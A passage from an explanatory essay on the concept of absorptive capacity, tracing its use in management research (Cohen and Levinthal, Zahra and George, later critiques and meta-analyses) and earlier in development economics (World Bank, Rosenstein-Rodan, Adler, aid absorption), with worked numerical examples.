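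These results could hold even if leaks on balance discouraged research in every industry, but less in some than in others. To see whether leaks ever encouraged research, Cohen and Levinthal looked separately at the four broad industry groups that had enough lines of business: food processing, chemicals, machinery and electrical equipment. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies did more research where more leaked, after allowing for demand and the relevance of science. When units that did no research were included, the estimates were still positive but just missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Cohen and Levinthal say this was not a direct test of their model. Because each group contained only part of the data, they had to use a simpler equation that left out how hard it was to learn and how much the firms depended on one another.

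The direction of cause is also uncertain. If, as the theory says, research makes companies better at using other people's findings, an industry that does a lot of research will have many capable imitators. Those imitators may be the reason its managers report that patents and secrecy work badly. Heavy research would then be at least partly causing the leaks. The finding would still be evidence that research builds absorptive capacity, but it would not show that companies do more research in order to absorb what leaks.

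Cohen and Levinthal compared industries over a single three-year period, so they couldn't see whether companies changed their research after leaks in their industry became more or less common. Later economists followed industries over time, but asked a somewhat different question. *Mapping the two faces of R&D*, which uses data on industries in twelve OECD countries, finds that R&D was important both for innovation and for catching up with more advanced technology elsewhere. This is more direct evidence than the spending data that research helps people learn from others, but it doesn't show whether companies had that benefit in mind when they set their budgets.

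## What did Zahra and George change, and did later studies support it?

Cohen and Levinthal's data showed how much companies spent on research, but not what became of outside knowledge once it reached them. Shaker Zahra and Gerard George (2002) addressed that later stage in *Absorptive Capacity: A Review, Reconceptualization, and Extension*. They also wanted to clarify a concept that researchers had by then defined in several ways. They redefined absorptive capacity as a set of routines and processes by which a firm acquires, assimilates, transforms and exploits knowledge, whereas Cohen and Levinthal had emphasized what the firm already knows.

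They took this emphasis from the dynamic capabilities view, a school of management research that explains a firm's lasting success by its ability to change its resources and skills as its markets change. On this view, one good result is not enough, because the firm may not be able to repeat it. If the paint company launched a hospital paint only because one of its chemists happened to be married to a microbiologist, it used outside knowledge once but has no routine for doing so again.

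### Learning much and using little

The paint company acquires knowledge when it finds the paper on stopping bacteria and licenses the method from the university. It assimilates the knowledge when its chemists work out why the method works. It transforms the knowledge when they combine it with what they know about paint, perhaps by realizing that an additive they already use against mold could carry the new compound to the surface of the wall. It exploits the knowledge by making the paint and selling it to hospitals.

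Zahra and George grouped acquisition and assimilation as potential absorptive capacity, and transformation and exploitation as realized absorptive capacity. A firm can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose the paint company hires three microbiologists, who in one year find and understand 40 results that could matter for paint. They write a clear memo on each. The factory managers don't read the memos, the sales staff never hear of them, and only two results end up in a product. This company has high potential capacity but low realized capacity.

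A company with the opposite problem would turn nearly everything it understood into products but understand less and less of what was new. Zahra and George therefore valued both potential and realized capacity. They expected the first to keep a firm flexible enough to change direction, and the second to produce most of its innovation and profit.

Zahra and George called the ratio of realized to potential capacity the efficiency factor, and expected firms with a higher ratio to perform better. The paint company used two of the 40 results it understood, so its ratio is 0.05 if we count results. But a competitor that understood only four results and also used two in its products would have a ratio of 0.5. The paint company could even raise its ratio by firing two of its microbiologists, because it would then understand fewer results. The ratio is therefore useful only if we also know how much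 the firm understands.

It is also hard to say what ratio a firm should aim for. Perhaps 30 of the 40 results would have made the paint worse or more expensive, and the microbiologists did useful work by finding that out. Counting results also gives a trivial one the same weight as a breakthrough, and there is no agreed unit for measuring both halves of the ratio. The efficiency factor is more useful as a way to ask where knowledge gets stuck than as a number to maximize.

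### What starts the process and who keeps the profit

In Zahra and George's model, a firm's outside sources and past experience determine what it could learn, but it may not try until something prompts it, which they called an activation trigger. Some triggers come from inside the firm, such as a crisis or a merger, and others from outside, such as a new technology or a change in government policy. If a new regulation required hospitals to reduce infections from surfaces, the paint company might start reading microbiology papers that its chemists could have read years earlier. The trigger also affects where the firm looks. In this case, the staff would search for ways to kill bacteria and might ignore an equally useful finding about paint that dries faster.

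Zahra and George expected social integration mechanisms to narrow the gap between potential and realized capacity. These mechanisms are the formal and informal ways in which people in a firm share knowledge, such as a coordinator who works across departments or a network of friends. For the company with 40 memos, a monthly meeting between the microbiologists and the factory managers would probably help more than hiring a fourth microbiologist.

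Protection from imitation comes at the end of the model, where it affects how long a firm keeps the advantage it gains by turning knowledge into a good product. Where patents and other protections are weak, Zahra and George expected realized capacity to bring a lasting advantage only to firms that guard their knowledge in other ways, such as secrecy. Cohen and Levinthal had been interested in an earlier effect of protection, on how much research firms do. The two effects are compatible, and one can help a firm while the other hurts it. Weak patents let the paint company learn more from its competitors, but also let its competitors sell a copy of its hospital paint.

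### Todorova and Durisin's objections

Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin (2007), in *Absorptive Capacity: Valuing a Reconceptualization*, thought that Zahra and George had lost an important first step, recognizing the value of outside knowledge, and wanted to restore it as a separate step. Cohen and Levinthal's definition began with recognition, but Zahra and George's began with acquisition. Firms often fail before they acquire anything because they don't see why a finding matters to them. The managers in the earlier lockout example, who still believed a ten-year-old estimate of their chances in microbiology, would never have reached acquisition.

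Zahra and George have a partial answer, since they defined acquisition as identifying knowledge as well as obtaining it, and their triggers help explain why a firm starts to look. But judging what knowledge is worth having is a different skill from obtaining it. A company with an excellent licensing department can still license the wrong things. A manager who looked only at how well the company acquired knowledge might miss that mistake, which Todorova and Durisin's version makes easier to see.

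Todorova and Durisin's second objection was that transformation is an alternative to assimilation, not the step after it. Drawing on psychology, they argued that people assimilate an idea when it fits what they already think, perhaps with a small adjustment. When it doesn't fit, they have to change their way of thinking, which is transformation. The paint chemists can easily assimilate a new binder, because it is one more ingredient that holds paint together. But if they think of paint as a covering that just sits on a wall, they may need to rethink what paint is for before they can make sense of a paint that fights bacteria. They might also move between the two processes, first treating the new compound as an ordinary preservative and rethinking only when that fails.

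If this is right, it undermines the division into halves. Transformation would be one of the ways a firm comes to understand something, so it would no longer belong only with putting knowledge to use. The efficiency factor would then compare two quantities that each include part of the same process.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Zahra and George mostly used "transformation" to mean combining new knowledge with what the firm already has, which a firm may have to do even when no individual has to rethink anything. The chemists may understand the new binder within an hour, but the factory still has to change its mixing temperatures and the buyers have to find a supplier. So transformation can follow assimilation in a whole organization. Todorova and Durisin's account seems to better describe how an individual chemist thinks. Zahra and George could also give up the fixed order and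 keep their main distinction, because a firm can understand a finding without using it, regardless of the steps in between.

Todorova and Durisin also made some smaller points. They thought that social integration affects every part of the process, not just the middle, and can do harm. A close-knit group may share knowledge quickly but also agree quickly that an outsider's idea is worthless. They wanted the model to include power, since influential managers or customers can decide which knowledge a firm uses. If hospitals buy only 2% of the company's paint, managers who sell to house painters may keep the new product off the factory's schedule. They also added feedback, because what a firm absorbs this year becomes part of what it knows next year. Zahra and George had included past experience as an input to their model, but they gave it less attention than Cohen and Levinthal had.

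Easterby-Smith, Graça and colleagues (2008) also discussed power, along with the boundaries that knowledge has to cross, in *Absorptive Capacity: A Process Perspective*. They complained that quantitative studies had failed to show what goes on inside absorptive capacity. That complaint applies to Todorova and Durisin's version as much as to Zahra and George's. Finding out whether chemists assimilate a finding and then transform it, or do one instead of the other, would require watching them work.

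### A concept that scholars cited without examining

Many researchers didn't use the concept carefully enough for the order of the steps to matter. Lane, Koka and Pathak (2006), in *The Reification of Absorptive Capacity*, analyzed 289 papers from 14 journals to see how researchers had used the concept. They concluded that the field had reified it, meaning that researchers had stopped stating the assumptions behind it and treated it as "a general-purpose solution to an increasing range of problems". They identified five such assumptions and thought that reification had stifled the research.

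Suppose a researcher finds that some companies learn more than others from the same trade fair, writes that they had more absorptive capacity, and cites the 1990 paper. If she measured only how much they learned, she has just given the difference a name. A reader may still take it for an explanation, and the next researcher may cite her paper as evidence that absorptive capacity matters. Management scholars therefore loosened the term themselves, and charities and their funders are not alone in using it without saying exactly what they mean.

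As the term spread, its meaning could easily have become less precise. By the time Zou, Ertug and George reviewed the research in *The capacity to innovate* (2018), articles in more than 900 journals had cited the 1990 paper nearly 9,000 times. Researchers had applied the concept to marketing, supply chains, entrepreneurship and international business, among other subjects. Some of this work was surely fruitful, but an author who wants to explain a supplier relationship has less reason to check whether prior related knowledge is at work than one who is testing whether such knowledge matters.

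As a remedy, Lane and colleagues proposed a model of exploratory, transformative and exploitative learning. This added another version of absorptive capacity to a field that already had several. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2010), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, reviewed the literature and found that researchers had mostly studied the tangible results of absorptive capacity and paid much less attention to how firms organize themselves and what individual employees do, although Cohen and Levinthal had devoted much of their 1990 paper to both.

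### Capacity depends on whom a firm is learning from

In *Relative Absorptive Capacity and Interorganizational Learning* (1998), Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin had argued that absorptive capacity belongs to a pair of firms, a "student" and a "teacher", and depends on how similar the two are in what they know, how they organize and pay people, and which business problems they are used to solving. They saw a different problem with the usual definition, which suggests that absorptive capacity belongs to one firm. If it did, that firm should be able to learn equally well from every other organization.

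They tested this on alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies. Firms learned more from partners whose basic knowledge, research communities and pay practices were like their own. These similarities also explained learning better than the learning firm's R&D spending did. Pay practices may matter because firms that reward researchers in the same way probably also have similar ideas about which problems deserve their time.

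The paint company might therefore learn a great deal from a maker of industrial coatings and almost nothing from a hospital's infection specialists, even with the same chemists on both projects. A single score for the company would average the two and predict neither very well. The theory should also lead us to expect that a similar partner may have less to teach. The coatings maker is easy to learn from partly because it already knows much of what the paint company knows.

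How much a firm can learn from a partner also changes over time. Schildt, Keil and Maula (2012), in *The temporal effects of relative and firm-level absorptive capacity on interorganizational learning*, used patent citations between alliance partners to track learning. Learning rose at first and later fell, and features of both the firm and the relationship affected the pattern. Measuring the same alliance in its first and eighth years could therefore lead to different conclusions about how well the partners learned from each other.

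### Three ways to measure it

Researchers have mostly measured absorptive capacity through research intensity, patents or surveys. Research intensity is R&D spending as a share of sales, and companies often publish the figures needed to calculate it. In 1989, Cohen and Levinthal treated this spending as partly a result of how valuable learning is to a firm, but later researchers used it to measure the firm's ability to learn. Because research also produces a firm's own discoveries, companies that spend more should be more innovative even if they learn nothing from anyone else. Research intensity also rises when sales fall, even if the company has become no better at learning.

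Patents are a more direct measure of knowledge. If the paint company's patents cite a university's patents, its chemists have probably used the university's work. But patent examiners add some citations, and many firms rely on secrecy or work in industries with few patents. Researchers also use patents to measure innovation, so if they use them to measure absorptive capacity too, they will find that the two go together without learning much about either.

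Researchers survey managers about how well their firm finds, understands and uses outside knowledge, which is the easiest way to score each of Zahra and George's four parts separately. But managers who think well of their firm may rate it highly on everything. Some questions also overlap heavily with the outcome being studied. A manager who agrees with a hypothetical statement such as "we quickly turn new knowledge into products" has nearly said that the firm is innovative.

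If surveys and research intensity measured the same thing, firms that scored high on one would usually score high on the other. But in the few studies that had both, Zou and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.185. Squaring that number gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 3%. Zou and colleagues suggest that research intensity misses some of the four parts of absorptive capacity. That may be true, but the surveys could also be measuring something else, such as managers' confidence in their firm.

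A Spanish review, *Conceptuación y medición del constructo capacidad de absorción*, reports that most theorists treat absorptive capacity as a complex process, while empirical researchers tend to reduce it to a single variable based on how much a firm knows.

### How strongly is it related to innovation and profit?

Zou and colleagues pooled the results of 241 studies in a meta-analysis to estimate an average effect. They reported results from surveys separately from those based on archival measures, which come from company records and are mostly research intensity.

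| Measure of capacity | Outcome | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Innovation | 0.476 |
| Archival | Innovation | 0.135 |
| Survey | Financial performance, as managers rate it | 0.364 |
| Survey | Financial performance, from accounts | 0.171 |
| Archival | Financial performance, from accounts | −0.005 |

In survey studies, absorptive capacity shares about 23% of the variation in innovation, which would make it one of the more important things to know about a firm. With archival measures, the figure is under 2%. The archival correlation is 0.041 in panel data, which follow the same firms over several years, compared with 0.200 in data from a single period.

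The results for financial performance suggest that managers' opinions inflate the survey figures. When researchers took performance from the accounts rather than from managers, its correlation with survey-measured capacity fell by more than half, to 0.171. It fell further, to 0.090, when Zou and colleagues adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished because they found little effect. Exaggeration may not explain the whole drop, since opinions about performance also cover things that accounts miss, such as customer satisfaction. But a manager's optimism would raise the survey scores for both capacity and performance without affecting audited profit.

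A weak link with profit doesn't refute the theory, because Cohen and Levinthal wrote that the benefits of absorptive capacity are indirect, and Zahra and George expected it to affect performance through new products and processes. Zou and colleagues tested this with a statistical model in which capacity could affect financial performance directly, through innovation, or through knowledge that the firm received from others. The estimated effect through innovation was 0.370 × 0.207, or about 0.077, and the effect through received knowledge was 0.394 × 0.133, or about 0.052. Together they total about 0.129, close to the overall association of 0.127. The direct effect was 0.005, too small to distinguish from zero.

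We would expect this if firms profit from outside knowledge only when they use it. But the model is based on correlations, so it can't show the order of events. Profitable companies can afford more research and more conferences, and might innovate more for that reason. Zou and colleagues also collected too few studies on two of the links, from received knowledge to innovation and to financial performance, so they took those correlations from an earlier meta-analysis.

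Zou and colleagues also found almost no correlation between absorptive capacity and a firm's size (−0.004 on average) or age (−0.040), so neither is much help in predicting a particular firm's capacity. This is only a mild problem for Cohen and Levinthal, whose argument about accumulated knowledge might lead one to expect more capacity in older and larger firms. They said that knowledge of a field builds up through work in that field, and a 60-year-old paint company may never have worked on microbiology.

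Zou and colleagues also found signs that absorptive capacity helps less with radical innovations than with small improvements. This would make sense if prior knowledge mostly helps firms learn things close to what they already know. But the difference shrank by about two-thirds, and was no longer statistically significant, once they controlled for features such as industry, country and firm size. Some of those analyses also included fewer studies, so the question remains open.

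More learning is not always better for a firm's results either. *Is absorptive capacity the "panacea" for organizational development?* (Pu, Liu and Ali, 2023) describes a study of small technology companies by Wales, Parida and colleagues, in which performance rose with absorptive capacity up to a point and then fell. Wales and colleagues thought that beyond that point, acquiring more knowledge cost more than it was worth. The paint company with 40 memos could easily be past that point, since it pays three salaries for two improvements. Other researchers found that higher capacity went with worse performance in some circumstances, such as among technology start-ups. In their own meta-analysis of 58 studies, Pu and colleagues found that the link with performance depended on how researchers measured it, on the economic setting and on the firms in the sample.

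In a much larger meta-analysis, *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment* (2024), Stettler, Moosauer and colleagues combined 145 studies of 434,985 firms. They found that the effect of absorptive capacity on innovation was almost twice as large in the smartphone era as before the internet or in its early years. They attribute this to the greater amount of information that firms can now easily reach. Some of the increase could also be due to surveys, which give larger correlations, if later researchers relied on them more.

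Stettler and colleagues found weaker effects on innovation where the law protects intellectual property strongly, as in North America and Europe. Cohen and Levinthal would have expected this, because strong protection leaves firms less to learn from competitors. The finding does not necessarily contradict Zahra and George's view that protection helps firms benefit from what they have learned, because they were writing about keeping an advantage over competitors, not about innovation. Where patent protection is weak, a firm might invent more and still earn less from each invention.

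The average effect was also twice as large in services and low-tech manufacturing as in high-tech industries, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that absorptive capacity matters most where learning is difficult. Perhaps nearly every surviving semiconductor company already has so much of it that a little more makes little difference, while a paint company whose staff can understand a biology paper has few rivals that can do the same. Stettler and colleagues also found that absorptive capacity had about twice as much effect on bringing products to market as on invention, which fits a theory about using other people's discoveries.

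### Is there evidence for the four parts?

The division into two halves has some empirical support, but the sequence of four steps has much less. Bouguerra and colleagues (2020) describe the usual assumption that potential and realized capacity have different causes. Jansen, Van den Bosch and Volberda (2005) tested this in the units of a large European financial services company. According to Zou and colleagues' summary, job rotation, participation in decisions and links between departments mainly raised potential capacity, while close ties among staff and efforts to socialize newcomers mainly raised realized capacity. If the two halves were one ability, the same practices should have helped both about equally. The study covers a single company, though, and can't show that its staff went through the four steps in order.

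Zahra and George's emphasis on social integration also has some support. Zou and colleagues compared 22 studies and found that absorptive capacity was more closely linked to innovation in those where firms scored higher on social integration. They present this only as indicative, because they compared study averages and looked at one factor at a time. The studies with well-integrated firms may have differed from the others in many other ways.

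Lane, Salk and Lyles (2001) tested Cohen and Levinthal's original three parts in *Absorptive capacity, learning, and performance in international joint ventures*. They proposed that different factors influence how well a joint venture understands, assimilates and applies its foreign parent's knowledge. For example, they expected trust between the parents to help with understanding, and the venture's own learning structures to help with assimilation. So evidence that absorptive capacity has several parts doesn't by itself favor four parts over three.

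Results vary with the number of parts that researchers use. Maldonado, Salaiz and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Stock of the Absorptive Capacity Construct and its Dimensions*, combined 330 correlations from 96 studies that treated absorptive capacity as one thing, as two or as several. The links with innovation and financial performance differed among these versions, but they also differed between surveys and archival data. Since researchers usually need surveys to score the parts separately, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from dividing the concept and how much from surveying managers. George was an author of the 2018 meta-analysis, which treats absorptive capacity as a single quantity in its main results and does not report separate effects for the four parts he had proposed.

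*In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (Song, Gnyawali and colleagues, 2018) replaced the four parts with a firm's effort (what it invests in building knowledge), its knowledge base (what it knows now) and its processes (how it spreads knowledge internally). For the paint company, these would be its microbiology budget, what its chemists know about bacteria, and whether anyone holds the monthly meeting. An outsider could check each of these much more easily than the moment when assimilation turns into transformation. In the paper's meta-analysis, absorptive capacity had a positive effect on firms' results overall. Effort had the smallest average effect of the three, but researchers had measured it most often. Studies that rely on research spending alone therefore probably understate how much absorptive capacity matters, while surveys of managers probably overstate it.

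## What did development economists mean by a country's capacity to absorb capital?

Management researchers found absorptive capacity hard to measure because they never agreed on a unit for knowledge. The development economists who used the term before them could measure capital in dollars, but they also had to decide when a country was using that capital well, and until the mid-1960s most of them left that vague.

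### From lending slowly to giving more

Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney (2007), in *Big Push versus Absorptive Capacity*, trace the idea to the World Bank's annual report for 1949. Eugene R. Black, the Bank's president, presented the report that September. The Bank's summary of his speech, *Address by Eugene R. Black, President of the Bank* (1949), refers to members' "capacity to absorb and service external loans".

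Demuth had explained the thinking behind this in his speech in May. In three years the Bank had lent about $650 million to eight countries. He said it could find the money for every sound project that would be ready for a foreign loan in the next few years, but few such projects existed. One small member country, for example, wanted to divert a river to irrigate a desert and generate power. Before the Bank could lend, somebody had to do the engineering, find out who would buy the power and the crops, compare the scheme with others, and hire competent managers. Demuth therefore thought it misleading to contrast the world's almost unlimited needs with its limited capital. He had a motive to blame the borrowers' plans, because he was also explaining why his employer had invested so little in development. Still, money alone would not have completed the steps he listed.

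Eight years later, Millikan and Rostow (1957), economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the same idea to argue for more aid. *A proposal* called on rich countries to provide as much capital as poor countries could productively use. Under that rule, donors should give more to any country that can productively use more than it receives.

Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, who had collaborated on the book, estimated the total need in *International Aid for Underdeveloped Countries* (1961) at about $4.5 billion a year for 1961 to 1966, including technical assistance and a reserve for emergencies. He expected the need to be temporary, because a growing country can save a larger share of new income than of existing income. Asian countries saved about 7% of their income, but he thought they could save 20% to 25% of any increase. A country with an income of $1 billion would then save $70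 million. If its income grew by $200 million and it saved a quarter of the increase, its total saving would rise to $120 million, or 10% of its new income, and it could pay for much more of its own investment.

Rosenstein-Rodan thought the amount of aid a country got in the meantime should depend mostly on its absorptive capacity, which he defined as its ability to use capital productively. He thought many countries could raise their investment by 20% to 30% within a few years. He doubted that they could go much faster, because foreign experts can supplement a country's own administrators but can't replace them. The summary of Black's speech had conflated the capacity to absorb capital with the capacity to repay it, but Rosenstein-Rodan separated them. He thought the capacity to repay should determine whether aid came as loans or grants. If a country could use $50 million well but repay only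 $20 million, donors should give much of the rest as grants or on very easy terms.

Rosenstein-Rodan suggested three ways to estimate capacity. An economist could look at how fast a country's investment had grown over the past five years or more, whether its savings had risen, and how well it was run. He thought that "businessmen, economists, or even average tourists" would mostly agree on the last point. They may have agreed about the best-run and worst-run countries, but their impressions were a weak basis for allocating billions of dollars.

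Past investment is also a poor guide, because a country that has received little aid may have invested little only for lack of money, and would then look unable to use more. The economist Hollis Chenery proposed a similar measure in 1964. Adler objected that investment may have grown only because savings or aid did, and that some of it may have been wasted.

### Adler's schedule

By then the vagueness mattered for policy. Some officials believed poor countries could use far more money than donors were offering, while others took the shortage of good projects as a sign that these countries already had more than they could use. The Brookings Institution convened a group from the World Bank and two other lending agencies to discuss this. John Adler, who directed the World Bank's Economic Development Institute, wrote the resulting study. Its foreword calls absorptive capacity an important concept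 that people had "used rather uncritically in the past".

Adler replaced the single number with a schedule of the returns a country can expect on each further amount of investment. Suppose a country has four possible projects, each costing $10 million.

| Project | Expected yearly return | Total invested if the country builds this and everything above it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing the road to the port | 15% | $10 million |
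| Irrigation | 9% | $20 million |
| Cement works | 6% | $30 million |
| Second airport | 2% | $40 million |

As with the nonprofit's grant, the amount the country can absorb depends on the minimum return required. It can absorb $20 million at 8%, because only the road and the irrigation meet that minimum, and $30 million at 5%.

The answer also depends on whether the bar applies to each project or to the whole program. Together the four projects earn $3.2 million a year on $40 million, or 8%. An official who looked only at the total could conclude that the country can absorb $40 million at a bar of 8%, twice the correct figure on Adler's schedule, even though the last $20 million would earn only 4%. Rosenstein-Rodan's definition allows this mistake because he asked only that total investment cover its costs and yield a reasonable increase in income.

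Now suppose the cement works would earn only 6% because nobody in the country has run one, and that training managers would raise its return to 10%. The country could then absorb $30 million at the higher bar. If the training cost $2 million, it would bring in another $400,000 a year, a return of 20%, which is more than any of the four projects earns. Even with the cost of training included, the cement works would earn about 8.3% and still pass. Adler similarly concluded that when new investment earns little, a whole economy may grow faster by spending on the inputs that capital lacks than by adding more capital.

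Accepting lower returns instead would leave the cement works as badly run as before. Adler criticized a manual of the American aid agency that required a return of 6% on local money but only 3.5% on American money. He thought this could make sense only if nobody could find a better project or soon remedy the lack of skills, and that it was wrong to assume this as a general rule. He also expected governments that accepted low returns to have less to invest later. In the example, the country could build the airport and count the money as absorbed, but the airport would earn only $200,000 a year toward later projects.

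### Whose estimate of the return?

The schedule consists of forecasts, so people who agree on the bar can still disagree about capacity. If a cautious lender expects the irrigation project to earn 7% instead of 9%, the country's capacity at a bar of 8% falls from $20 million to $10 million. Adler thought such uncertainty was probably the main reason estimates of capacity differed so much. A project's supporters tend to play down what could go wrong, while foreign lenders may be too cautious because they aren't used to the risks of poor countries.

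Economists also have to decide which results to credit to an investment. Adler describes railway modernization plans that combined new equipment with closing unprofitable lines and dismissing unneeded staff. Suppose such a plan costs $10 million and saves $1 million a year, but $600,000 of the savings comes from closing unprofitable lines, which the railway could do without new equipment. The investment earns 4%, not 10%. If investments must earn at least 8% to count toward a country's capacity, crediting this one with all the savings would overstate that capacity by $10 million.

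The opposite mistake is to leave out benefits. An irrigation authority might collect water charges worth 6% of what it spent, while the farmers gain much more from better harvests. Adler would count the value of the extra crops, less the farmers' other costs of growing them. He would not count the profits of every company that buys steel from a new mill, because the mill sells in an open market and its revenue is a reasonable measure of its contribution. In a country where markets work badly, it is harder to decide which benefits to count, so its capacity is harder to estimate.

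### What capital needs in order to work

Co-operant factors are the things that capital needs to be productive, such as skilled workers, managers and information. Adler took their supply as given when he defined capacity, and used them to explain why returns fall as investment grows. He expected returns to start high and drop steeply in a poor country, and to decline gently in a rich one. He based the high start on a rough estimate by the economist Simon Kuznets that capital earned at least twice as much in poor countries as in rich ones. He had no comparable figures for the steep drop, so he inferred it from the scarcity of promising projects.

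He sorted the shortages into five kinds. The first was a lack of knowledge about a country's resources and suitable technology. Nobody can design a dam without records of river flow, and collecting them takes years. Engineers had also struggled to make newsprint from tropical wood, a problem that more money for paper mills would not have solved.

A country may also lack skills, and Adler distinguished the skills needed to prepare a project from those needed to build and operate it. Foreign engineering firms could supply people to build it, at least if the project was large enough to pay for them. People who could appraise a project were scarce even in rich countries, so he suggested training them in both rich and poor countries.

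Adler treated management separately because he doubted that anyone could teach it systematically. Large companies could hire managers from abroad, but small ones couldn't afford to, and state companies often couldn't for political reasons. Governments tended to put successful civil servants in charge of state companies instead. He thought these civil servants often had the technical knowledge but were poor managers, partly because they disliked taking risks.

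The other two kinds affect an entire economy. Investors may stay away because of banditry or riots, or because it takes too long to get a permit. Finally, Adler believed that social and cultural attitudes held investment back, for example when people were unwilling to accept fixed hours and supervision. He gave no evidence for this, and a worker who refuses a factory job may have a better use for the time.

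Technical assistance, meaning foreign experts, advice and training, can help supply missing knowledge, skills and management. Adler expected it to improve institutions only slowly and to have no effect on culture. It also takes time to work, so he concluded that countries have a limited capacity to absorb technical assistance as well. The people who would benefit most from training are often the same few officials who are already preparing the projects.

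Adler saw little point in general advice on raising absorptive capacity because each project lacks something different. A highway department with too few engineers may be unable to use another dollar while the irrigation department could use millions. The limit can also disappear if investors can bring in everything they need. Adler thought the capacity for oil investment in empty parts of the Sahara might be unlimited as long as oil companies could import managers and technicians along with drilling equipment.

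Sometimes the missing factor is just local money. Donors often paid only for foreign equipment and left the recipient to pay for local labor and materials. A talk by the World Bank's treasurer, kept among Demuth's papers, gives the example of waterwheels and dynamos that would be useless without a dam. A poor government might turn down such equipment because it can't afford the dam, and a donor might then conclude that the country lacks capacity. Adler also noticed that governments short of local funds favor projects that need a lot of imported equipment, even if others would do more good.

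### Why capacity grows with time

In the short run, a country can only invest in projects that are ready to start. Adler thought that within three or four years it could also build projects that had looked feasible but still needed engineering, and could find or train some of the people it lacked. In the example, the country might absorb $20 million this year, and another $10 million once the managers of the cement works finish their training. Over longer periods, capacity depends on how the country as a whole develops. It can also shrink, and Adler thought this might have happened in parts of Africa that France had controlled, where administration may have become less efficient.

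R. S. Eckaus's entry on absorptive capacity in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* defines it as the idea that new investment becomes less productive as the rate of investment rises. The speed of investment therefore matters as well as the amount. A country might use $60 million well over six years but waste half of it if it spent it all in one year.

The evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. *Aid absorption* (Haider 2018), a review written for Britain's aid ministry, describes Andrea Presbitero's study of periods when governments rapidly increased public investment. Projects begun in those periods were less likely to succeed, which fits the theory, but the effect was fairly small, particularly in poor countries with little capital, where Adler expected returns to drop most steeply.

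### When a larger sum earns more than a smaller one

Adler pointed out that when projects depend on one another, each extra dollar invested doesn't always earn less than the one before. A hydroelectric dam is hard to build in small stages, and it is profitable only if customers soon use most of its power. His example was the Volta project in Ghana, where an aluminum smelter could be the customer.

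Suppose a power station costs $20 million and would earn 3% a year by itself, because the nearby towns use little electricity. A smelter that can't run without the station costs another $20 million, and the two together would earn 9%. If projects must earn at least 8%, the country can absorb $40 million when it considers the pair, but nothing when it considers only the station. The station alone would bring in $600,000 a year and the pair $3.6 million, so adding the smelter would bring in another $3 million a year, a 15% return on the second $20 million.

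If a donor tested the country with a small grant, the station would do badly because nobody had built the smelter. The donor might then wrongly conclude that the country couldn't use more money.

The theory of the big push extends this reasoning to a whole economy. Rosenstein-Rodan argued in 1943 that a poor country may need to make many connected investments at once, because each depends on the others for customers or supplies. Later versions of the theory include a poverty trap, in which a country is too poor to make the investments that would make it richer. A country in this trap might gain little from small amounts of aid but a great deal from a large amount.

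Adler accepted the argument for a few linked projects but doubted that many poor countries could manage a truly big push, because they would run out of managers and skilled workers. The smelter gives the station a customer, but it also needs engineers. If the country has only enough engineers for one site, it may not finish either project if it tries to build both.

Rosenstein-Rodan contributed to both theories, although people now use one to ask for more aid and the other to resist it. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney explain that both theories start from the obstacles that poor countries face. In the 1950s and 1960s, economists used absorptive capacity as a criterion for mobilizing aid. By 2005, when aid seemed likely to increase a lot, the term had become a warning about waste. Jeffrey Sachs, who wanted to double aid, replied that limited capacity "is not an argument against aid"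 but the reason countries need it.

Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney think some countries are probably in a trap, particularly those the United Nations classes as least developed. They note that several countries that later grew received a lot of aid at first. In South Korea, aid fell from 6.3% of national income in the 1960s to 0.1% in the 1980s, and in Botswana from 18.8% in the 1980s to 1.9% in 1990–2003. A successful push should produce this pattern, but aid also becomes a smaller share of income when a country grows for any other reason, and we can't tell from these figures what would have happened without it.

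### Four meanings of the same complaint

According to Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney, people who say that a country can't absorb more aid may mean any of four things: donors can't disburse the money, the money disrupts the economy, each extra dollar does less good, or aid weakens the country's institutions.

**Slow disbursement.** Recipients often still haven't received or spent aid money years after donors promised it. Haider describes the simplest measure of capacity as what a country spent in a year divided by what donors offered. A country that spent $60 million of $100 million has a ratio of 0.6, but no one can tell from the ratio whether to offer less or to help the country spend more. Donors cause some of the delay, since a small ministry may have to deal with a dozen of them, each with its own forms and conditions. Haider cites research in which ministries sometimes struggled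 more because they didn't know donors' procedures than because of poor management or education. In some cases, training staff in such matters reportedly raised capacity by as much as 100% in two or three years.

A high ratio doesn't show that the money was used well, either. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney quote the economist Jakob Svensson, who saw a strong bias among donors toward paying out whatever they had committed, however the recipient performed. The ratio would then be close to one even if the money achieved nothing.

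A large inflow of aid can push up local prices or the value of the currency, which makes a country's exports more expensive abroad. Economists call this Dutch disease. Studies disagree about how often aid causes it, and Haider reports that a 2017 study by Jonathan Temple and Nicolas Van de Sijpe found no symptoms of it. One reason may be that a country with many unemployed workers can produce more before its prices rise.

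Critics also worry that aid arrives unpredictably, but exports fluctuate too, and aid may rise when they fall. Guillaumont and Guillaumont Jeanneney compared the swings in exports alone with the swings in exports and aid combined, and found that aid usually made the total steadier. Their figures differ widely between two versions of the paper. In the earlier version, *Absorptive Capacity* (2007), aid was stabilizing in 71% of cases. In the later version, which covers shorter periods, it was destabilizing in fewer than a tenth.

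**Falling returns** is the sense closest to Adler's. Researchers usually test for it by comparing aid with economic growth across countries, using an equation in which the benefit of aid can rise and then fall. Suppose aid worth A percent of national income adds 0.2A − 0.005A² percentage points to yearly growth. The first 10% adds 1.5 points, the next 10% adds 0.5, and any aid beyond 20% reduces growth.

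Haider found that researchers often put the turning point at about 20% of national income, but estimates run from 8% to 45%. Some of these studies count emergency aid, which countries receive because their economies are already in trouble, so aid may look harmful when it isn't. Writers who call the turning point a country's absorptive capacity have also set a very low bar, perhaps without noticing, because the turning point is where more aid adds zero growth. If a donor in the example wanted at least 0.1 points of growth for each extra percent of national income given as aid, capacity would be 10%, half the turning point.

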